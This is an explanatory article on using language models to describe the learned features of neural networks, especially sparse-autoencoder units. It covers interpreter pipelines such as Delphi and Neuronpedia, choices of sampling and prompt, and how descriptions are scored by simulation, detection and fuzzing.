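# Using language models to describe the learned features of neural networks: closed and open-weight interpreters compared

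## What is a learned feature, and why is a language model asked to describe it?

Automated interpretability is a family of methods in which one language model describes the internal parts of another. Engineers choose a neural network's layout and training data, but training sets its billions of numbers, so nobody can look up what a given part responds to. To find out, researchers collect text on which the part is active, show that text to a language model and ask for a short description in plain English. The describing model may be a commercial one that only its owner runs, such as Claude or Gemini, or one that anybody can download. That choice affects what a description costs and who can repeat the work. Researchers have found it harder to settle whether it also affects the quality of the description.

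### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while rarer strings break into several. For every token, the model computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last list to predict the next token. These numbers are called activations. A neuron is one position in the lists that multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers compute. Its activation might be high on one token and close to zero on the next hundred.

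An obvious way to study a network is to take each neuron, gather the text on which it is most active, and look for what the snippets have in common. This works for some neurons, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Image models also have polysemantic neurons, including a well-known one that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

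One likely cause is superposition. A model can use far more concepts than it has neurons, and most concepts are absent from most text. It can therefore store each concept as a pattern spread over many neurons, with little risk that two patterns will interfere with each other.

Neurons can end up with several meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a toy case in which a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each require a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three options the rest of the time. Its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the neuron with two meanings. Partly for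 this reason, the group gave up on building language models whose neurons each have one meaning and looked for a way to separate the meanings after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are patterns over many neurons, then the pattern is the thing to study, and the difficulty is finding it. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train for this purpose. Its input is *x*, the list of activations at one place in the language model for one token. It has two halves:

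- The encoder computes *f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*). The list *f* has many more entries than *x*, and the function σ sets negative entries (in some versions, all entries below a threshold) to zero.
- The decoder computes *x̂* = *Df* + *c*, an attempt to rebuild *x* from *f*.

The SAE learns the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c*. Each entry of *f* is one unit of the SAE, and each unit has one column of *D*, which is a direction in the language model's activations. The rebuilt *x̂* is the sum of the active units' columns, each multiplied by how active its unit is, plus the fixed offset *c*.

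Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ·*S*(*f*). The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using units. Bricken and colleagues penalised the total activation of all units, while Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, penalised the number of non-zero units. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer units. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every input over thousands of units, and nothing would push any one of them towards a single meaning.

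The language model in the *Towards Monosemanticity* experiment had 512 MLP neurons, which the main SAE split into 4,096 units. One of these units responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this unit is active. That share rises from 25% where the unit is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. A search through the original neurons would have missed this pattern, because the neuron that tracks the unit most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

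That model had only one layer and was small by commercial standards. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, using SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million units. Fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the SAE recovered at least 65% of the variance in the activations from them. One unit responds to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The decomposition is far from complete, since up to 35% of the variance is missing and roughly 65% of the units in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

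Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" for a unit of an SAE, because a unit produced by training may not match any concept the language model uses. The term "learned feature" avoids implying such a match if it means only a neuron or an SAE unit, whatever it responds to.

### Too many to label by hand

An SAE's units have numbers but no names. Unit 31,164,353 of the largest Claude SAE is called "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" only because somebody looked at the text on which it fires. A person can do this for a handful of units in an afternoon, but the dataset behind *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* covers 458,752 neurons in one fairly small model, with 32 snippets of text for each. At one minute per neuron, a person working full time would need almost four years to describe them all.

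SAEs make the problem much worse. Gemma Scope, a release for Google's downloadable Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million units in total, many of which probably overlap. Working through them at the same pace would take about 250 years. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) has since added SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, some with a million units each.

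So researchers have a language model describe the features. The procedure has three roles, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a real feature.

The **subject model**, the one under study, reads a large body of text while software records where the feature is active. In this case, the activating examples included "will return to about its", "and a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

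The **interpreter** is the language model that reads these examples, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. Here it wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these words often indicate a return, a reversal or some other shift.

The **scorer** is a language model that reads the description and a new set of snippets, then predicts which snippets activate the feature without seeing its activations. Here, the set mixed "We needed to go back-to" and "The term 'regression' was" with unrelated text. The scorer's accuracy is easy to measure because the true activations are already recorded.

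The description in this example is sensible but loose. Read literally, it also covers "she walked into the shop", where nothing returns or reverses. A test that mixes activating snippets with unrelated random text would rarely reveal this problem.

Many papers call the interpreter the "explainer". One model can fill more than one role. Paulo and colleagues, for example, mostly used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as both interpreter and scorer.

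The method grew out of hand labelling, in which researchers read a neuron's top examples and wrote down what they saw. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated this by having GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, partly because some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as citations and Korean, that no short phrase covers. SAE features looked like a better target. Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues at Anthropic applied the procedure to these features, and Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, then built an open-source pipeline that anyone can run on millions of features. In their tests, SAE features scored clearly higher than neurons.

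### Closed and open-weight interpreters

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, where they send text and get text back. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay private. Claude, Gemini and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are examples.

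Outside researchers need an open-weight subject model because recording activations requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic could train SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet because it owns the model. The interpreter only has to read snippets and write a phrase, so it can be a closed model used through its owner's service. Researchers therefore commonly pair an open-weight subject with a closed interpreter.

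That is the usual pattern on Neuronpedia, a free, open-source site created by Johnny Lin. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and similar directions, and the subject models it lists, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, are open-weight. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site also covers 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models. A typical feature page shows the text that activates the feature most, a description and sometimes a score. Visitors can also enter their own sentence to see whether it activates the feature.

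The interpreters on the site have changed over time. The older documentation in Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* names GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. In November 2025 the site replaced many of its Gemma Scope descriptions, and Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* explains that the new prompt was designed for models that reason before they answer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The even cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote all the recent descriptions of Gemma 3 features listed on Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, the page for one of the site's standard prompts. By August 2026 the box for requesting a new description showed Claude 4.5 Haiku. Flash-Lite and Haiku are at the cheap end of their makers' ranges, which makes sense with millions of features to describe.

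Open-weight interpreters are more common in research papers. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for most of their work and published the resulting descriptions with Neuronpedia, so not all of the site's descriptions come from closed models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two mid-sized open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each of which wrote descriptions and tested the other's. Neuronpedia has also experimented with natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations directly into text without needing an interpreter to read examples. It reports that this sometimes gave reasonable descriptions of SAE features, but there was not yet a proper write-up with tests.

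The descriptions vary in quality. Flash-Lite described a feature that fires on "React DevTools Profiler" as "browser developer tools", which fits. It described a feature that fires on the name of a restaurant in Modena as "study what". For a third feature it never reached an answer, and the site saved several hundred words of its reasoning about "Lookout", "locked" and "DIAG" as the description.

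Interpreters also give conflicting descriptions of the same feature. Neuronpedia's *oai token act pair* lists three descriptions of one feature in the small model Gemma 2B, all by OpenAI models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both wrote that it responds to the names of places, while GPT-4o-mini wrote that it responds to discussions of economic agreements or negotiations. The snippet next to all three looks like a reference to the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, which doesn't fit any of the descriptions.

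## How does a pipeline turn activation examples into a description?

Interpreters are given only a small sample of a feature's activity, which makes it less surprising that their descriptions of the same feature differ. In the pipeline by Paulo and colleagues, which EleutherAI released as a software library called Delphi, the interpreter gets about 1,300 tokens of text per feature, roughly two pages, out of the 10 million run through the subject model. Researchers have to decide which tokens to include, how to mark them and what to ask about them. Paulo and colleagues tested most of these choices one at a time, and later studies have not always reached the same conclusions.

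### From 10 million tokens to one line

The pipeline first runs the subject model on 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of text for training language models, split into passages of 256 tokens. It records every non-zero feature value. Each token has fewer than 60 of these, so the record stays manageable even for an SAE with more than 100,000 units. Every later step uses this record.

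For each feature, the software finds where the feature was active and cuts out 32-token excerpts. The active token can be anywhere in the excerpt, so the amount of text before it ranges from almost none to plenty. The software picks 40 excerpts to show the interpreter.

Delphi then puts double angle brackets around the active tokens, using one pair for each run of consecutive tokens. After the excerpt, it lists each active token with its strength. In one of the prompt's examples, the brackets enclose "over the moon" in "and he was over the moon to find", and the list gives "over" a 5, "the" a 6 and "moon" a 9. OpenAI's 2023 pipeline instead printed one token per line, followed by a tab and a number. Delphi's format keeps the sentence in one piece, which is closer to how a person would read it.

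The interpreter receives the excerpts with a page of instructions that cast it as a "meticulous AI researcher" looking for patterns in language. It should briefly describe what the examples have in common, summarizing the pattern instead of giving examples of the marked words. It may skip uninformative excerpts, but it must not mention the brackets or list possible answers. The last line of its response must begin with a fixed label so that the software can extract the description and discard the rest.

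The prompt also contains a few worked examples with their answers. One includes the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and its answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

Instructions like these probably shape the descriptions a good deal. The description of the example feature in the previous section, "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", is the kind of abstract summary that Delphi's prompt requests. In *FADE*, a study of description quality, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) instead instruct the interpreter to build the description around a token if it keeps turning up. One of their worked examples has three sentences in which "all" is the active word, and the answer is "Presence of the word 'all'."

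Their prompt differs in two other ways. It states that activations depend only on the words before the active token, because the subject model processes text from left to right, so a description should not rely on what comes afterwards. It also lets the interpreter answer "NO CONCEPT FOUND". Delphi's prompt has no such option, so the interpreter has to write a description even when its 40 excerpts are unrelated.

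### Which examples to show

A feature active on one token in a thousand has 10,000 active tokens in Delphi's sample, but the interpreter receives only 40 excerpts. Pipelines have traditionally shown the excerpts with the strongest activations, as OpenAI did with each neuron's top five. The alternatives draw from the whole range of strengths. Random sampling picks from all the activating excerpts, while stratified sampling sorts them by strength, splits them into ten equal groups and takes the same number from each.

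Paulo and colleagues compared the three on more than 500 features of a 131,000-unit SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They tested each description on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts. Detection is the scorer's accuracy at telling which excerpts activate the feature, and fuzzing is its accuracy at telling whether the right tokens are marked. The embedding score comes from a small model that measures how closely the description resembles each excerpt. These are the medians:

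| Examples shown to the interpreter | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Baseline: a random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random and stratified sampling score almost the same, as expected, because the ten groups are equal in size. A random draw of 40 excerpts already takes about four from each group, so stratifying only removes some of the chance variation. Top examples score slightly lower on fuzzing and detection but higher on the embedding score. These gaps are small compared with the differences between features. Under stratified sampling, the middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.69 to 0.87.

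The test also favors the broader samples. Its 100 activating excerpts included ten from each tenth of the range, the same mix that stratified sampling shows the interpreter. In a July 2024 post on an early version of the pipeline, EleutherAI acknowledged that matching the test excerpts to the interpreter's examples should raise scores. Descriptions from top examples might well score higher on a test that used only strong activations. The later paper's breakdown by activation strength also suggests this. Descriptions from top examples were better at ruling out non-activating text but missed more of the weakly activating excerpts.

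Two features show what can go wrong in each direction.

The first is an early-layer feature. Given the top examples, the interpreter described a buffer as "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", whether in a building, a chemical reaction or a computer. Given examples from across the whole range, its description covered buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The feature seems to respond to similar-looking words, most strongly to "buffer". The narrow description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93.

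The second feature responds to food, and often to leftovers. The interpreter identified this from the top examples, and its description scored 0.89 on both tests. When given random examples, it wrote a description that began "Tokens often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which is true of nearly any English sentence. That description scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than a description picked at random.

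On detection, the wider sample gained 19 points for one feature and lost 35 for the other, although the medians differ by only two points. No single sampling rule suits every feature. An obvious remedy is to write several descriptions and keep the one with the best score. Parkhamchuk and Payne did roughly that in *Automating interpretability with agents*, a project from a fall 2025 research program. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest scorer beat Delphi's standard output, but they thought it was exploiting the scoring method instead of finding better descriptions.

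It's also unclear how much weight a description should give to weak activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature's strongest examples often suggest one clear pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of all activations, look different and much noisier. For the Arabic-script unit from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a random sample of activations would include some text in other scripts. That text is part of what the feature does, even if it looks like noise, and a description that leaves it out will be wrong about many of the places where the feature is active.

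Many researchers still show only top examples. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) attributes one of its baseline methods to Paulo and colleagues but gives the interpreter the top 20 examples, although Paulo and colleagues favored a different sampling method. As a compromise, Puri and colleagues drew their examples evenly from the 1,000 sentences with the highest activations, to avoid depending on a few outliers. Those sentences are still the top 0.001% of their 89-million-sentence corpus.

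Even with a fixed rule, the results depend partly on which examples happen to be drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the random draw of examples for features in two subject models. The descriptions stayed similar in wording, but the scores of individual features changed a lot. On three of the four scores, the ten best features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in the next. Average scores were much steadier, so the medians above are more reliable than the score of any single feature. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues recommend that papers report the corpus, the number of examples and how they were selected, the number of draws, the interpreter, and at least one measure of stability.

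### Number of examples, prompt format and reasoning

More examples help up to a point. Paulo and colleagues found that the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 20 and 0.76 with 40, then fell to 0.75 with 60. Detection scores followed the same pattern, rising from 0.71 to 0.74 and then falling to 0.73. Puri and colleagues measured "clarity", which is high if new text written from the description activates the feature more than ordinary text does. For SAE features, clarity rose from 0.56 with five examples to 0.57 with 15 and 0.60 with 50. Although the two studies used different scores, both found that going from a handful of examples to several dozen raised scores by a few hundredths.

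Two studies tested ways to show the strength of an activation. When Paulo and colleagues left out the numbers and kept only the brackets, fuzzing and detection scores each fell by 0.01. Puri and colleagues compared brackets with a plain sentence followed by a list of its active words and their strengths on a scale from 0 to 10. The list did slightly better, raising clarity from 0.57 to 0.59 and purity, which measures whether strong activations belong only to the described concept, from 0.69 to 0.72.

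Puri and colleagues point out that this contradicts earlier work by Dami Choi and colleagues. The differences are small, so the disagreement may not matter much in practice. The comparison is also imperfect because the brackets in *FADE* gave some information about strength, with one pair marking a weak activation and two marking a strong one. Delphi's prompt includes both brackets and numbers, and neither study compared that combination with numbers alone.

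Other comparisons of prompt format change several things at once. *Semantic Regexes* compares OpenAI's older prompt, which comes with five examples, to the marked-text prompt, which comes with 20. A difference in results could be due to the format or the number of examples.

Asking the interpreter to reason in writing before it answers (chain of thought) did not help. In Delphi's version, the interpreter lists up to five of the marked words and looks for a pattern in them, notes what the excerpts share more generally, and then forms a hypothesis. Median fuzzing stayed at 0.76, detection fell from 0.74 to 0.73 and the embedding score fell from 0.68 to 0.65, while each description took much longer to produce. In EleutherAI's earlier tests, the model similarly tended to overthink, focus on irrelevant details and produce a vague description. EleutherAI suspected that the interpreter's size and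 compression might be partly responsible. This result may not carry over to newer models, many of which reason before every answer even when not prompted to.

Worked examples made more of a difference. Puri and colleagues varied their number from 0 to 20 and found the following for SAE features:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
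| 1 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Responsiveness measures whether natural text that expresses the described concept activates the feature more than other text does. Most of the improvement comes from the first five worked examples. Going to 20 more than doubles the text the interpreter must process, from about 1,400 to 3,400 tokens per feature, and adds only another point or two.

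The overall quality of the pipeline can affect the scores more than any of these settings does. The descriptions by Puri and colleagues scored higher than those Neuronpedia then had for the same SAE on clarity (0.57 against 0.43), responsiveness (0.78 against 0.67) and purity (0.69 against 0.60). The two pipelines used different prompts and prepared the text differently, so it's hard to tell which difference raised the scores. Puri and colleagues also used their own evaluation to improve the prompt, which probably gave their descriptions some advantage on it.

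### What the interpreter never gets to read

A 32-token excerpt holds about two dozen words, so a feature that responds to a surname only if the person appeared several paragraphs earlier would look like a feature for surnames. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to handle such features badly and left them for future work, since longer excerpts require either fewer examples or a more powerful and expensive interpreter. They tried slightly different excerpt lengths and found no significant change in the scores. That is reassuring for most features, but the median score would barely reflect a minority that depend on distant text.

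Rare features may never reach the interpreter. In the 131,000-unit SAE, an average of 30% of the features in each layer were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. A feature that is never active has no examples, so it gets no description. When the subject model read passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of the features were never active, so some features seem to need longer passages to become active.

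The choice of corpus matters at least as much. The Pile, another public text collection, is closer to the SAE's training data than RedPajama-v2, and only 1% of the features were never active on it, even in passages of 256 tokens. Inactivity was less of a problem for the smaller SAE for the same model, which has 16,000 units. Only about 10% of its features were active fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2, which suggests that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to particular kinds of text.

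For features that do activate, the median detection score was similar with the Pile (0.76) and RedPajama-v2 (0.74). The choice of corpus mainly affected which features got a description at all. Van der Ben and colleagues also found too few examples for some features, using much smaller samples of 320,000 tokens. Among the features they examined in Pythia-160M, a small subject model, 258 had at least one activating example in the Pile but only 215 had one in Wikipedia. For a larger model, Apertus-8B, requiring exactly ten examples per feature cut the number of usable features by 51%.

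A description can also fit poorly when it is applied to a different dataset. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that ready-made descriptions, which usually come from a broad sample of the internet, are likely to be worse than descriptions based on the researcher's own dataset. That seems right, because the buffer feature's top examples might be about Buffy if the dataset contained only television reviews.

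Cleaning the text can also remove evidence of what a feature responds to. Puri and colleagues split their corpus into single sentences, dropped the shortest and longest 5%, and deleted duplicates and anything that consisted only of numbers or symbols. The remaining examples are tidier, but a feature that responds to tables of figures or to very long sentences would lose much of its evidence, and the interpreter could not detect the loss.

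The interpreter sometimes misses patterns that are present in the excerpts. Parkhamchuk and Payne read the descriptions that Delphi produced for the first 50 features in a Gemma 2 2B SAE, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the interpreter, and judged that 19 failed. Two were plainly wrong. One described a feature as responding to "short substrings", when it responds to tokens that end in the letter "u". Language models process whole tokens and are often bad at noticing the letters inside them. Another three descriptions were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word list of days of the week and time ranges. Parkhamchuk and Payne described the same feature in 14 words, as "temporal information in formal event announcements" with some qualifications.

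In seven more of the failures, the description was too broad or too narrow. The remaining seven involved features that are easier to understand from their effect on the model's output, which Delphi's standard prompt does not show.

The right breadth for a description is particularly hard to determine because, in the standard setup, every excerpt activates the feature. The interpreter has to infer the limits of the pattern without any excerpts in which the feature is inactive.

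### What newer pipelines change

Several newer pipelines provide that missing contrast. According to EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for Delphi, the library now has an optional mode that adds non-activating text to the prompt. A similarity search finds passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. In the documentation's example, the interpreter gets up to 15 activating passages and five non-activating ones. A non-activating passage like "she walked into the shop" could help the interpreter describe the feature that responds to returns and reversals. The default run is otherwise close to the original and uses 10 million tokens and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B.

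Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used a more compact design in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to detect AI-written text with features that a person could inspect, so they needed to describe tens of thousands of features. For each feature, their pipeline sorts documents into groups by the feature's peak activation, adds a group in which the feature is inactive, and picks ten documents across the groups. It cuts each document down to 20 tokens on either side of the peak and brackets every token above 10% of the feature's highest value. Centering the excerpt on the peak keeps it from starting arbitrarily at the active token, which can happen in Delphi.

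The interpreter, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives the excerpts grouped by strength and writes a description of at most 20 words. It also writes a list of keywords and a longer description, which appear in the tool's interface but are not used in scoring. The short descriptions range from "typos or misspellings within technical or academic documents" to the much less informative "punctuation marks like periods and apostrophes". The examples come from the documents used to train the detector, so the descriptions at least fit the kind of text the tool is for. Very rare features get no description.

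Other groups have turned the interpreter into an agent that can run its own experiments. In *SAGE* (2025), one language model proposes several descriptions from the strongest examples, and another writes new text to test them. The subject model then processes this text, a third language model examines the resulting activations, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each description. These steps repeat until a description is accepted. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a similar cycle, in which an agent generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about a feature.

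An agent can look for evidence that the original excerpts lack. Parkhamchuk and Payne built one that could write sentences to try to disprove its own hypothesis. When one feature seemed to respond to "video", the agent tested sentences about music videos. These did not activate it, so the agent concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence. Delphi had described another feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that this feature responds to nouns related to television.

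Across 27 features, though, the agent averaged 81.6% on detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%, and cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. It often lost track of earlier findings during long runs. On one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then made 45 attempts to reword its answer, which gained two percentage points. The agent could probably be improved, but these results suggest that more investigation does not automatically produce a better description.

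In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe features without using activation examples. They take a feature's direction from the SAE's decoder, insert it into a language model's activations, and train the model's later layers to describe the feature. The trained model can also describe features it was not trained on, including those from separately trained SAEs. Because the method needs no excerpts, it can describe features that are rare in the corpus, but it requires a model whose weights the researchers can change.

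## How is a description scored?

Most scoring methods test how well a scorer can predict a feature's activity from its description. They differ mainly in what the scorer predicts, which can be a number for every token or a single yes or no for a whole excerpt. The same description can do well on one task and badly on the other.

### Simulation

Scoring methods are usually compared with simulation, which Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and eight colleagues introduced in OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI group ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2, and GPT-4 described each neuron from the five excerpts that activated it most. GPT-4 then served as the simulator. It received only the description and some new text, and predicted how active the neuron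 would be on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations, taken over all the tokens in the test excerpts together:

*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*pᵢ* − *p̄*) / √( Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² )

Here *aᵢ* is the true activation on token *i*, *pᵢ* is the predicted activation, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions have a perfect positive linear relationship with the true activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

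Suppose the true activations on five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2) and the simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both lists average 2, so the differences from the average are (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) and (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2). The products of the paired differences add up to 60, and the squares add up to 48 and 80, so the correlation *r* is 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97.

The simulator missed the last token completely, but this barely lowered the score because the strong token contributes 48 of the 60. If it had caught the weak token and missed the strong one, predicting (0, 0, 0, 0, 10), the score would have been exactly 0. The overall size of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so predicting (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) also gives 0.97. This is convenient because a short phrase rarely indicates how large the activations should be.

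The score depends heavily on the test text. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain almost nothing to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix a neuron's strongest excerpts with random ones. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) mention another reason for including the strongest excerpts: a polysemantic neuron may have no short description that covers everything it does, but may have one for its strongest activations.

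Even so, the scores were low. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, roughly one in 300, and considered most of them not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calculated an average of 0.160 from OpenAI's published predictions for a sample of 400 neurons.

The neurons themselves seem to be a large part of the reason scores are low. In one experiment, the OpenAI group searched layer 10 for directions (weighted mixtures of neurons) that would score well. These averaged 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the neurons, but the search optimized the score itself, so some of the gain may have come from fitting the test.

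Average scores rose slowly with the interpreter's size, and GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by people. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on random neurons, using GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator for both. With OpenAI's original prompt, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.096 and GPT-4 averaged 0.121. With a simpler prompt, which gave the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, GPT-3.5 scored 0.125 and GPT-4 scored 0.124.

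The two models described different random samples of neurons, so the comparison isn't exact. But GPT-4's advantage seems to have come largely from handling an awkward prompt better, one in which a number followed every token. Changing the subject model affected scores more than changing the interpreter did, and scores fell steeply as the subject model got larger.

### The case for a yes/no test

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to consider every token. Paulo and colleagues also object to it in principle. Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of text, so they argue that a description should mainly help a reader tell where the feature is active and where it isn't. On this view, a description is a binary classifier, a rule that sorts text into two groups.

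An early post by EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall, meaning that it covers nearly all the activating text, but low precision, because much of what it covers doesn't activate the feature. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it misses every "won't stop".

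Simulation is better at detecting errors in the narrow description than in the broad one. Given the broad description, a simulator will predict that the feature activates on every "stop" in the test text. Few of those predictions will be wrong if half the excerpts strongly activate the feature and the rest are random.

A common score for a yes/no test is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating items called active + share of non-activating items called inactive)

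Going back to the five tokens with activations (0, 0, 8, 0, 2), the two kinds of score can rank predictions in opposite orders:

| Prediction | Correlation | Balanced accuracy over the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 10, 0, 0): strong token only | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 1): both tokens, equal strength | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 10): weak token only | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The second prediction identifies exactly the right tokens but has a lower correlation than the first, which misses one. Both rankings are valid because they measure different things, and someone who wants to know what drives a feature to its highest values may reasonably prefer the first prediction.

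Paulo and colleagues support their view by arguing that SAE features are so sparse that a simple predictor could capture most of the variation in a feature's activations. The predictor would give the feature's average active value wherever the feature is active and zero everywhere else. If so, most of what a description needs to predict is whether the feature is active.

Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee this, though. Chen derives a formula for a related purpose that also covers this case. If a feature is active on a fraction π of tokens, a perfect yes/no predictor has a correlation with the true activations of

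*r* = √( (1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²) )

where κ is the standard deviation of the active values divided by their average. For a rare feature, π is close to zero and hardly affects the result. What matters is κ, or how much the activations vary when the feature is active. With κ = 0.5 the correlation is 0.89, and the predictor captures 80% of the variance. With κ = 1 it captures half, and with κ = 2 only a fifth. The argument works for a feature that is either off or on at a fairly steady level, but it is much weaker for one with many faint activations and a few very strong ones.

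### Detection and fuzzing

Detection is the most direct version of the yes/no test. The scorer receives the description and five excerpts in shuffled order, with nothing marked, and returns a list of five ones and zeros. A one means the excerpt should activate the feature.

The prompt's worked examples show that the task involves some judgment. In one of them, a careful person could easily have answered differently. The description is about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The answer given in the prompt is yes for an excerpt about a tight end and for one about tackles and guards. It is no for two excerpts unrelated to football and for one about a defensive end, which is also a football position.

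In the first version of the test, EleutherAI used 50 activating excerpts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random non-activating ones. A scorer that answered yes every time would get 50 of the 70 right, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, no better than guessing. A scorer that recognized 40 of the 50 and rejected 18 of the 20 would have a balanced accuracy of (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85. The later tests by Paulo and colleagues used equal numbers of each kind, so plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same.

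Detection doesn't measure whether a description identifies the tokens that activate the feature. An excerpt about a tight end counts as a success whether the feature responds to "tight end", the player's surname or the team's name.

Fuzzing is meant to fill this gap. The scorer again gets the description and five excerpts, now with some tokens in brackets, and answers yes for an excerpt only if every bracketed token fits the description. In the test's worked example, the answer is yes for an excerpt with "tight end" in brackets and no for one with "about" and "men" in brackets, even though the second excerpt is also about football.

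The difficulty of the test depends on how researchers make the incorrect examples. EleutherAI's first version took excerpts that did activate the feature and moved the brackets to other tokens. These are hard to catch because the topic still fits the description, so the only error is where the brackets are. When EleutherAI checked individual features by hand, it found that the scorer completely missed these mislabeled excerpts, and suspected that the task was too hard.

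In the more recent runs that Chen examined, the wrong items are excerpts that don't activate the feature at all, with brackets around a sample of their tokens. These are easier to reject because both the topic and the bracketed tokens are usually wrong. Chen also found that the placement of the brackets can itself reveal the answer.

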